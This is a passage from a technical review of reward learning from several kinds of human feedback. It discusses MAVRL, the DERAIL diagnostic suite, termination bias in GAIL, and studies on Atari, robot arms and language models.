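where R is the trajectory's return and F is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three ratings with cutpoints at 0 and 2. A trajectory with a return of 1 gets the middle rating 46% of the time, and one with a return of 3 gets the top rating 73% of the time. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model allows for people who rarely give the highest score.

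For stops, the model adds up the agent's recent mistakes. If Δₜ is the value the agent lost by its move at time t, the probability that the teacher intervenes at time τ, having not done so before, is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

A larger λ means a less patient teacher, and ρ determines how slowly the teacher forgets earlier mistakes. The experiments used ρ = 0.1. With λ = 1, an agent that makes one mistake of size 1 and then acts perfectly has a 63% chance of being stopped on the mistaken move, 10% on the next and 1% on the one after. The simulated teacher therefore reacted almost entirely to the latest move.

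In Jeon and colleagues' model, a stop means that standing still would have been better than continuing. In MAVRL, a stop is instead evidence that recent moves were worse than the best available, and a run without a stop is evidence that they were not much worse.

#### The joint objective

One neural network takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward. A second network estimates Q. MAVRL trains both to maximise

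Σ E[log P(feedback | R, Q)] − λ_KL·KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ_TD·L_TD

The first term adds the log-probabilities of all four kinds of feedback, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities. The second penalises reward estimates that move far from the starting assumption, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The third keeps the two networks consistent, since the reward for a move should equal Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In the three-cell corridor, for example, the direct route is worth 8 from the first cell and 9 from the second, so the reward for the first move is 8 − 9 = −1. Because of the third term, the program doesn't have to solve the whole task again each time the reward estimate changes.

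Earlier methods often added a separate loss for each kind of feedback, with weights chosen by hand. MAVRL has no such weights, but its assumptions about the teacher similarly affect how much each kind of feedback influences the result. For example, raising the assumed β for comparisons gives them more influence.

### Results on grids and control tasks

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grids, with a cliff, a sparse reward and a trap, and on three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets about 100.

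In a visualisation of the rewards learned on the grids, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the teacher's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the map but sometimes led to high reward estimates for cells that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified places to avoid.

With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored 100.0 on the cliff and sparse grids and 95.3 on the trap grid. With demonstrations alone, it scored 95.0 on the sparse grid. Adding stops raised this to 100.0, but the difference is small enough to be chance. On Lunar Lander, it scored 115.7 with demonstrations alone, and no combination scored as high. Extra feedback shouldn't make an exact Bayesian learner worse on average if its model of the teacher is right, so the approximations in MAVRL or its training may have caused the drop.

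Even the learned rewards that produced near-perfect behaviour were not close to the true rewards. With all four kinds of feedback, the EPIC distance was 0.481 on the cliff grid and 0.520 on the trap grid, compared with about 0.71 for unrelated rewards. The lowest distance on the sparse grid, 0.380, came from a combination of feedback types whose policy scored only 82.3.

The learned rewards were also useful when the tasks changed. Baur and colleagues made moves on the cliff and trap grids more random, altered the pendulum's proportions, and added wind and stronger gravity to Lunar Lander, then trained new policies on the same rewards. On the grids and the pendulum, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback together worked better than rewards learned from one kind. On Lunar Lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone worked better than the combined rewards.

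#### Averaging separate models

A simpler way to combine feedback is to train one reward model for each type and average their outputs. This scored 94.1 on the sparse grid, nearly as high as MAVRL, but it did far worse than MAVRL on the cliff grid (54.9) and the trap grid (47.3). On Lunar Lander it scored 59.9, about half as much as demonstrations alone.

Baur and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in the models' scales and shaping. Suppose one model, trained on error-free comparisons between routes to a goal, learns a weight of −1 for the rug and 0 for the goal. A second model, trained on demonstrations, learns −0.1 and 2. The averages are −0.55 and 1, so the robot would cross one rug cell to reach the goal. But error-free comparisons don't determine the scale, so the first model could just as well have learned −10 and 0. The averages would then be −5.05 and 1, and the robot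 would stay at home.

MAVRL also matched or outperformed a slower method that samples possible rewards and solves the task for each one. On the grids, that method took about 155 seconds to learn a reward, while MAVRL took under 5.

### Equal budgets

In the main experiment, the amount of feedback varied greatly between kinds:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
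| Each of the three grids | 1 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 4 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 32 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

A learner with all four kinds of feedback received the sum of each row, or 385 pieces on a grid, while a learner with only comparisons received 64. The learner with all four kinds could have done better just because it had more data.

Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test that gave every learner the same amount of feedback, 64 pieces on most tasks and 256 on Lunar Lander. A search program decided how to divide this total between kinds of feedback. On the grids, a single informative kind often beat a mixture, and the best mixtures were pairs. No learner scored above 88.2 on the sparse grid or 75.5 on the trap grid, although the learner using all four kinds had scored 100.0 and 95.3 in the main experiment. Much of the earlier success on these two grids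 therefore depended on having more feedback.

The control tasks provide little evidence that mixing kinds of feedback helps when the total is fixed. Baur and colleagues report that mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on these tasks, but Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to show much difference, since every learner scored at least 97 on both. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and the best mixture scored slightly lower, at 112.4.

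Even this test doesn't compare feedback types at equal effort, because it counts a whole demonstration and a single stop as one piece of feedback each. The search program also chose the division by how well the final policy scored on the true reward, which a learner outside the lab wouldn't know.

### Corrupted feedback

Combining kinds of feedback could also protect a learner from a teacher who is bad at one of them. Baur and colleagues tested this on the grids, with the same amounts of feedback as in the main experiment. They added noise to the ratings, made the teacher much slower to press stop than the learner expected, or made comparisons and demonstrations nearly random while the learner still assumed a reliable teacher.

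| What they corrupted, with all four kinds in use | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons, ratings or stops (one at a time) | 90.3 to 100.0 | 90.0 to 100.0 | 91.9 to 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The other kinds of feedback almost completely made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. A learner that used only demonstrations did even worse, and its score fell from 95.0 to 9.9 on the sparse grid. Each score comes from only ten runs. On the sparse grid, the average of 50.0 and its standard error match five complete successes and five complete failures.

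Baur and colleagues conclude that corrupting the demonstrations does most of the damage and that corrupting the other feedback types adds little. The results on the cliff and sparse grids fit this conclusion, but on the trap grid, corrupting every feedback type lowered the score well below the score with only the demonstrations corrupted.

The design probably explains part of the pattern. Each grid had only one demonstration, so no others could offset it, whereas 64 random comparisons would partly cancel out. The learner also assumed that demonstrations were the most reliable feedback, with β = 10, which may be why they did the most damage. At that value, a teacher is about 22,000 times less likely to choose a move worth 1 less than the best one, so a single random move counts as strong evidence. By contrast, the normal simulated teacher picked the better of two ten-move fragments only 62%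 of the time when their total rewards differed by 1.

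## Using tiny tasks to find faults in learning algorithms

MAVRL scored lower on Lunar Lander with all four kinds of feedback than with demonstrations alone. On such a complicated task, it is hard to tell whether the extra feedback or the algorithm was at fault. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a suite of much smaller tasks to separate such causes. Most of the tasks test for one suspected weakness, so a low score points to a particular part of the algorithm. Freire and colleagues compare the tasks to unit tests, the short checks programmers run on single parts of a program.

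The tasks were designed for isolation, parsimony and coverage. Isolation means each task tests one capability or one known failure. Parsimony means keeping each task as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly, suits many algorithms and can be repeated often enough for a reliable average. Coverage means the suite tests a wide range of abilities, since an algorithm can pass one narrow test and fail elsewhere.

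Freire and colleagues tested six algorithms, some in several versions, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps per run. A perfect expert gave the demonstrations, and a simulated teacher answered the comparisons. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for the expert. They left most settings at their defaults, so a low score could reflect a poor setting instead of a flaw in the algorithm.

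### RiskyPath and lucky outcomes

RiskyPath has four states, and each run lasts five moves. From the start, s₀, a safe route leads through s₁ to the goal, s₂. A shortcut leads straight to s₂ half the time and to s₃ the other half. Once the agent reaches s₂ or s₃, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 per move in s₂ or −100 per move in s₃. The reward in s₀ and s₁ is 0.

If each move earns the reward of the state it leads to, the safe route returns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The shortcut returns 5 or −500, so its expected return is −247.5. The shortcut would be worth taking only if s₃ gave a reward of at least 0.6 per move.

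The task exposes a fault in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning from demonstrations. The method uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. For tasks that involve chance, a tempting extension is to multiply exp(return) by the probability of the moves turning out that way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why this goes wrong. The multiplication adds the logarithm of the probability to the return, as if the agent could buy good luck for a small fee:

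| Run | Return | Log of its probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shortcut, lucky | 5 | −0.69 | 4.31 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | −500 | −0.69 | −500.69 |

Under this model, the lucky shortcut is 1.36 times as likely as the safe route, however bad s₃ is, and the unlucky shortcut almost never happens. No real agent could behave this way, because anyone who takes the shortcut lands in s₃ half the time. A learner using the model can therefore wrongly conclude that a reward favours the shortcut.

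Maximum causal entropy, a later version of the method, takes into account that the agent must choose an action before knowing its outcome. It did well on RiskyPath, while the original did poorly. Both learned from demonstrations by the same perfect expert, so the failure came from how the original handles chance. On a larger map with unreliable moves, an experimenter could easily have blamed the demonstrations.

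### EarlyTerm and the reward for staying alive

The two EarlyTerm tasks each have three states. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can go back or move to the third. Reaching the third state ends the episode, which otherwise ends after ten moves. Every move earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible in EarlyTerm+ and end it as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

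| Behaviour | Return on EarlyTerm+ | Score | Return on EarlyTerm− | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first opportunity | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |
| Acts at random | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 | 0 |
| Stays to the end | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27, reported as −1 |

The tasks test for termination bias. Many programs set the reward after an episode ends to zero instead of learning the value of ending. The agent then prolongs the episode if the learned reward is positive for every move, and ends it quickly if the reward is negative for every move. Either behavior may have little to do with the demonstrations.

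Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is prone to this bias. It trains a neural network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for moves that look like the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. If an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, the first formula gives a reward of 0.69 per move, so an agent would stay in either EarlyTerm task because staying gives a total of 6.9 and leaving gives 1.4. The second formula gives −0.69 per move, so the agent would leave.

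Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the opposite. An experimenter who ran only one of these tasks would have rated some versions as perfect and others as useless, and one who ran only the other task would have given the opposite ratings.

#### Why a better discriminator doesn't remove the bias

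Freire and colleagues adapted the tasks from an example by Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. It has the same layout as the three-cell corridor. The expert walks from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes back once from cell 2 to cell 1 before finishing. Half of its moves are then from 1 to 2, a quarter are from 2 to 1 and a quarter are from 2 to 3, while the expert's moves are half from 1 to 2 and half from 2 to 3. The best possible discriminator gives these values:

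| Move | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 again.

Termination bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent earned about a third of the expert's reward without any demonstrations.

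Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state the agent enters after an episode ends. This helped a simulated robot arm learn from human demonstrations to reach for blocks and push them quickly, where GAIL with the always-positive formula failed. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the remedy doesn't distinguish episodes that end in success from those that end for other reasons.

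If an episode ends when a pole falls over or a car reaches its goal, the ending reveals much of the task. The documentation of imitation, a library of reward-learning programs, calls this an information leak. On CartPole and the mountain car, a learner then only needs to know whether the reward for each move is positive or negative. By default, the library therefore blocks GAIL and several other methods from training on episodes of varying length.

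The comparison-based learner had a different problem on EarlyTerm. It was trained on comparisons between fragments of equal length, which always have the same total reward in these tasks, so the answers carried no information. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and some runs matched the expert by luck while others did no better than random. The original method, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), removed variable-length episodes so that episode endings couldn't leak information about the task.

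### Branching, where the learner has to find the path

In Branching, the agent must pass ten forks with two directions each. One direction leads to the next fork and the other to a dead end. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly at all ten, which an agent moving at random does on average once in 1,024 runs.

The comparison-based learner did worse than the learners that used demonstrations because it had to discover the path first, whereas demonstrations show the whole path. It learns nothing from comparing two failed runs, since they have the same return, and only about one random pair in 512 includes a success. It also needs several successes before its reward estimate changes much.

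The teacher knows the true reward in both cases, but a teacher who only compares runs can't point out a path that the learner hasn't tried. Larian and colleagues' result for unlimited comparisons doesn't apply here because the teacher sees only pairs from the learner's own runs. On Branching, a single successful run paired with a failed one would be informative, so the weakness comes from both the kind of feedback and how the learner finds its pairs.

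### InitShift, where the expert never visits the right branch

InitShift reverses the advantage. In this small tree, the agent goes left or right at each branching point until it reaches one of four end states, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the top and goes right twice to collect 2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where it can reach only the end states worth 1 and −1.

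The demonstrations show that the rightmost end state is at least as good as the other three, but they don't show which of the two on the left is better, and repeating them doesn't help. A single comparison between those two does show which is better, and only the comparison-based learner succeeded.

Some demonstration-based learners did worse than random. They had learned a reward for actions as well as states, and since the expert always went right, that reward tended to be higher for going right. Going right leads to −1 from the learner's starting point. Learners whose reward depended only on the state scored close to random.

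Freire and colleagues designed InitShift to produce this result. The comparisons came from the learner's own runs, which started in the left branch, while all the demonstrations started at the top. One demonstration from the learner's starting point would have been enough to prevent the failure. InitShift is good evidence that demonstrations can fail when the teacher and learner start in different places, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Likewise, Branching doesn't show how often rewards are as hard to find as they are in that task.

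### Repairing the comparison-based learner

The comparison-based learner's results also varied widely between seeds. Freire and colleagues suspected that this was because its questions weren't diverse enough. The learner asks a teacher to compare pairs of runs by an agent that it is training on its current reward estimate. When the agent first reaches a good state, the estimate there is still essentially random and may be lower than the estimate for a familiar, mediocre state. If it is lower, training steers the agent away from the new state, and the teacher never sees the runs that would correct the estimate.

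A test on a 7×7 grid gave some support for this explanation. The agent had to reach the centre, and its observations included random numbers as well as its coordinates. Across 24 seeds, the average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the agent's behaviour varied, which stabilised training, but that too much noise made the true reward harder to recover.

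They then tried three repairs:

| Change | How it makes the questions more varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slower policy learning | The agent takes longer to settle on one way of behaving | A modest improvement on Branching |
| Random actions with ε = 0.1 | The agent replaces one action in ten with a random one when it produces runs for comparison | Similar or much better returns than the original on every task |
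| Exploration bonus | The agent earns extra reward for moves that rarely appear in past questions | Better on Branching, but poor on two tasks with many states |

The random actions worked best overall. They can correct a policy that is almost right, but are unlikely to correct one that is badly wrong. On Branching, half of the random choices match what the agent would have done anyway, so it departs from its policy at about 5% of forks. If a fixed policy has one wrong turn, a run succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. With three wrong turns, the probability is below 0.01%, which is worse than the 0.1% for an agent that moves entirely at random.

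All these tests used the same teacher and kind of feedback, so part of the comparison-based learner's poor result on Branching was due to its exploration. A small change to the program reduced this problem. Freire and colleagues tested the repairs on the same suite where they found the fault, so the improvements may be smaller on other tasks.

A small map can also show what a learner has misunderstood. In a garden gridworld from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the agent should visit every tomato cell. Standard comparison-based learning alternately improved and worsened as it received more answers. After 1,800 comparisons, the learner had seen many pairs in which the better run visited more tomato cells. These pairs fit the intended goal, but they also fit a simpler reward for being on any tomato cell. The paper's own method, which also learns from comparisons,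 didn't show this confusion.

### Mistaking an algorithm for a kind of feedback

Suppose an experimenter tests GAIL against the comparison-based learner on EarlyTerm+ to find out whether demonstrations or comparisons work better. With two of the three GAIL implementations, demonstrations would look excellent. With the third, they would look worse than random, and comparisons would look better. On EarlyTerm−, each implementation would lead to the opposite conclusion, even though the feedback would be the same in every case.

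The algorithms also differed widely on other tasks in the suite. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward, matched the expert at deciding which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum, while most of the reward-learning methods fell short. But it earned nothing when the task was to sort four numbers by swapping them, though most other methods did reasonably well. On a curve-tracing task, one implementation of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL, came close to the expert, and another did worse than acting at random.

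The program that trains the agent on the learned reward can also affect results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five implementations of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on 56 environments. Three implementations outperformed humans in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. If two research groups use different implementations, a gap between their results for demonstrations and comparisons could come entirely from that difference.

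Stop feedback has the same problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a supervisor who stops a spacecraft if it descends too fast near the ground. An existing algorithm that only tries to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their algorithm also keeps the agent close to an earlier, imperfect policy, and it learned to land. How useful stops appear can therefore depend heavily on what the algorithm combines them with. The result doesn't show that stops alone are enough, because the earlier policy supplied information that they lacked.

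This confusion is less likely with the exact methods in earlier sections. Jeon et al. and Ghosal et al. listed all the candidate rewards and used one update rule for every kind of feedback, so no kind had a better-trained network than another. When neural networks make this impossible, an experimenter can test several implementations for each kind of feedback and check whether the ranking holds. Pairing tasks like Branching and InitShift also helps, because a method that does well on both is less likely to have scored well just because a task suited its feedback.

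### What became of the suite

The tasks are now part of seals, a free software library. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) divides the library's environments into diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of common benchmarks. The renovation removed clues to the reward, such as episode endings and scores visible to the agent. However, seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* notes that most of the Atari games still display the score.

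*imitation* (2022), the paper that introduced the companion library, used five of the renovated tasks to benchmark its algorithms. All five have simulated robots and episodes that don't end early. But seals is still labelled "early beta", and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests* lists an open report that it doesn't work with version 3.1.1 of MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind those tasks.

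Recent diagnostic tools address related problems. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generates tasks with an explicit solution, so other researchers can check reported returns. It tests agents that already receive a reward, so it could help find faults in the training step but not in how a program interprets feedback. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses small grid tasks to diagnose and revise rewards written by language models. Its checks rely on signals such as how often the agent succeeds, and they were counterproductive on tasks that give reward at every step. The paper cautions that its results don't show that the approach works for rewards learned from human preferences, where the relevant signals may be unknown.

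## What carries over to larger tasks

Several findings from small grids reappear in video games, robot arms and language models, though often for a different reason. Larger tasks also have failures that rarely occur on a grid, where the experimenter usually gives the learner the right features and can often list every route.

### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Yannick Metz, András Geiszl, Raphaël Baur and Mennatallah El-Assady compared six kinds of simulated feedback. Six of their ten tasks involve making a simulated body run, walk, hop or swim. Three involve driving in traffic, and one uses a robot arm. They saved agents at different stages of training, cut the agents' runs into segments of up to 50 steps, and had a program give feedback:

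| Feedback | What the program supplies |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 based on the segment's return |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, leaving out near ties |
| Demonstration | A segment by a trained expert program |
| Correction | The expert's segment from the same starting point as the agent's, marked as better |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar moves |
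| Comparison of descriptions | Which of two such groups has the higher average reward |

Each dataset contained 10,000 segments, or 10,000 groups of moves for the descriptions. A neural network was trained on each kind of feedback to learn a reward. The learned reward was then frozen and used to train a new agent, which was scored by the true reward.

No kind of feedback was best on every task. Some learned rewards produced agents as good as the expert on three tasks, but results were much worse on others, such as Swimmer and Ant. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, except on Swimmer, where demonstrations did. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons on every task.

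The success of descriptions is only weak evidence that we should ask people for them. Each description gives the learner the average true reward of a group of moves, so 10,000 of them amount to a coarse copy of the reward function. A person would have to assign a number to every group, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect.

The amount of feedback also differs. On Larian and colleagues' small grid, demonstrations led when there were at most 20 queries of each kind. Here, the demonstrations contain about half a million expert moves, so the main results can't confirm or refute that demonstrations lead when there is little feedback. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. That test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the program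 had calculated them from the full dataset before the researchers reduced it.

The demonstrators were also imperfect, unlike most simulated teachers on grids. The four experts for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, had average returns from 3,717 to 5,860.

One finding that clearly carried over from the grids is that a learned reward can be close to the true one and still train a bad agent, or be far from it and train a good one. On Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents did poorly. On Humanoid, the correlations were lower, yet some agents came close to the expert.

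#### Noise and averaging

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding random errors to the true returns before deriving ratings and comparisons from them, so a comparison was most likely to flip when the two returns were close. For demonstrations, they added random errors to the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust to noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the network from relying on tiny differences between segments.

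These results depend heavily on how the program makes mistakes. A person who demonstrates badly takes a poor action and then has to deal with its consequences, whereas the program altered the recording after it was finished. Using one noise setting for every kind of feedback also doesn't make the teacher equally reliable at each kind, just as using a shared β doesn't.

Averaging the six learned rewards worked as well as the best single type of feedback on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but no better than the average single type on Walker2d. MAVRL's mixtures also showed clearer gains on grids than on control tasks. Corrections were the weakest type of feedback on HalfCheetah, and in preliminary tests there, mixtures did better without them.

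### The alternatives to a demonstration

Researchers can't list every trajectory a robot arm could take, so they have to choose which alternatives the learner compares a demonstration with. That choice changes what the learner can infer from the demonstration.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues turned each demonstration into a comparison in which an expert segment is preferred to a segment of random behaviour. They report that this worked better than using other poor behaviour as the alternative. For corrections, they paired the same expert segments with the agent's original segments. The difference between demonstrations and corrections in their results therefore comes from the alternative segment.

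*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula and omits the sum over alternatives. The method multiplies the probability of each set of weights by exp(β·w·Φ(ξ)). In the rug room, route A touches neither rug nor dirt, so demonstrating it affects only the learner's belief about the goal. With the eight candidate rewards and β = 1, the probability of the true reward rises to 25%, the same as for three other rewards that favour rug, dirt or both. Under the full formula, it rises to 44%.

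| Method | Alternatives to the demonstration | What demonstrating route A can show |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | A large sample of possible routes | Rug and dirt are bad, and the goal is good |
| Palan and colleagues | None | The goal is good |
| Mehta and Losey | Distorted copies of the demonstration | Rug and dirt are bad, if some copies touch them |
| Metz, Geiszl and colleagues | Random behaviour | The goal is good, if random runs seldom reach it |

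A result about "demonstrations" on a grid may therefore not apply to a larger task, even if the teacher does the same thing in both. The early lead of demonstrations on the grid depends on each one supplying many inequalities, whereas a single comparison with random behaviour supplies only one.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Jeon and colleagues' learner did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. Palan and colleagues built the same order into their method, which they tested on simulated driving, Lunar Lander and a robot arm reaching for a goal. The reward in each task was a weighted sum of three or four known features, and they scored the method by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

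Without a demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons on the driving task, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the arm to match what it achieved with one demonstration and ten comparisons. Two more demonstrations helped on Lunar Lander and, early on, in driving, but they slowed learning on the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations on that task.

They then asked 15 people to train a real arm in two ways, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They had chosen these amounts because a simulated teacher did about equally well with each. But the participants had to steer the arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. Participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better (p = 0.02), and they preferred that system for future use. They didn't find that system significantly easier to use, partly because the program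 took about 45 seconds to produce each question. The two amounts of feedback were therefore not equivalent for people, as Ghosal and colleagues' work on teacher reliability would predict.

The demonstration-only robot also failed in a way familiar from held-out maps, often learning to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. In one test layout, where the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. Leaving out the alternatives may have contributed, because the formula can credit a demonstrator for staying far from an obstacle even if every sensible trajectory does so.

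#### Atari games

In Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, the agent learns only from comparisons that a person makes between short clips of its behaviour during training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations, so the agent first learned to imitate a skilled player and then trained on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. A program made most of these comparisons using the game score, which the agent couldn't see.

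Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons already beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in four games. In two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one complete game, was enough for a significant improvement. In Enduro, where the human player was relatively poor, demonstrations made the agent worse.

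Demonstrations come first in the Atari method, as they did on Jeon and colleagues' grid, but for a different reason. On the grid, they ruled out many candidate rewards at once. In the main version of the Atari method, they train the agent and don't directly train the reward network. They bring the agent to parts of the game it would rarely find by chance, so that the clips are worth comparing. DERAIL's Branching task poses the same exploration problem.

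Ibarz and colleagues also trained a version of the reward network to prefer clips from the demonstrations to the agent's early clips. This helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall. A reward learned this way can penalise a strategy that is better than the demonstrator's.

The benefit of choosing queries carefully carried over less well to larger tasks. On Larian and colleagues' grids, carefully chosen queries nearly removed the differences between kinds of feedback. In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by the network's uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. The Atari learner had only a rough estimate of its own uncertainty, whereas Larian and colleagues' program had access to the true reward.

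When people gave the feedback instead of a program, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some annotators tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent moved in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

#### Language models and the role of cost

Language-model developers have also used demonstrations first and comparisons second. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it first had the model imitate answers written by people, then learned a reward from people's rankings of the model's outputs. As in the Atari experiments, the first stage trained the model without inferring a reward and gave people reasonable outputs to compare.

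Results from grids, games, robots and language models agree, but they don't confirm that demonstrations carry more information early and comparisons carry more later. Neither Palan and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues tested using comparisons before demonstrations. They compared a learner given both kinds of feedback with learners given only one, which shows that the two are often useful together.

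Cost could explain the order equally well. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) says comparisons have spread partly because they cost less than expert demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues write that a demonstrator has to know how to do the task, while an annotator only has to judge the outcome, and that pure imitation can't do much better than the demonstrator. A developer with a few expensive demonstrations and many cheap comparisons would have good reason to use the demonstrations first, even if another order were better for learning the reward.

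### Combining three kinds of feedback on a robot arm

Mehta and Losey tested how well a robot arm learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Fifteen simulated people taught the arm to carry coffee close to a table or to avoid passing over a laptop. Each learner received six interactions, either all of one kind or split evenly between two or three kinds. The learner that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons had lower regret than any learner that received only one or two kinds of feedback.

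This is stronger evidence for mixing kinds of feedback than most of the grid results, because the mixture used no more interactions than the alternatives. But as in MAVRL's equal-budget test, some kinds of feedback still took more effort than others.

Corrections did better than demonstrations, contrary to Larian and colleagues' ranking for small numbers of queries. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The robot received all its demonstrations before updating its reward, but it updated after each correction, so the next correction could address a remaining mistake. Their learner also compared each correction with distorted copies of that correction, so each one supplied more than one comparison. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the program made its corrections in advance to segments from other agents, and each correction supplied only one comparison. These differences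 may explain why corrections were the best single kind of feedback in Mehta and Losey's study and the worst in preliminary tests for the other.

A study with 15 people compared the full method with three other algorithms. The full method had lower regret than two of them on all three tasks, and lower regret than the third on one task. This supports the method as a whole, but the participants never used it with only one or two kinds of feedback, so the results don't show how much combining them helped. The algorithms that learned from demonstrations also allowed corrections, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from the intended behaviour that people chose to demonstrate the whole task again instead.

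### When the learner lacks a feature

In most of the grid experiments, the learner knows which features matter and only has to find their weights. Mehta and Losey tested what happens when a feature is missing. They gave Palan and colleagues' method, in a later version by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and ten comparisons from each of 500 simulated people. The reward depended on the distance to a bowl, the height above a table and the distance to a ball.

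When the method had all three features, it did better than Mehta and Losey's neural network, which learned the reward from positions alone. When one feature was missing, it did worse than the network, and its regret increased as it received more comparisons.

The rug room shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner's features include rug and the goal but not dirt. A teacher compares a clean route that crosses one rug cell with a route that avoids the rug but leaves three patches of dirt. Both reach the goal, and their true returns are 1 and −1, so the teacher picks the first. The routes differ only by the rug cell in the learner's features, so it learns a positive reward for rug. Similar answers would increase its confidence in this mistake. With the right features, extra answers from a reliable teacher would normally bring the learner closer to the true reward.

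The neural network also learned better from comparisons chosen by information gain than from random ones, unlike the network in the Atari experiments. But the learner here selected from 1,000 prepared trajectories on a task with only three relevant quantities.

### A robot that feeds the back of the head

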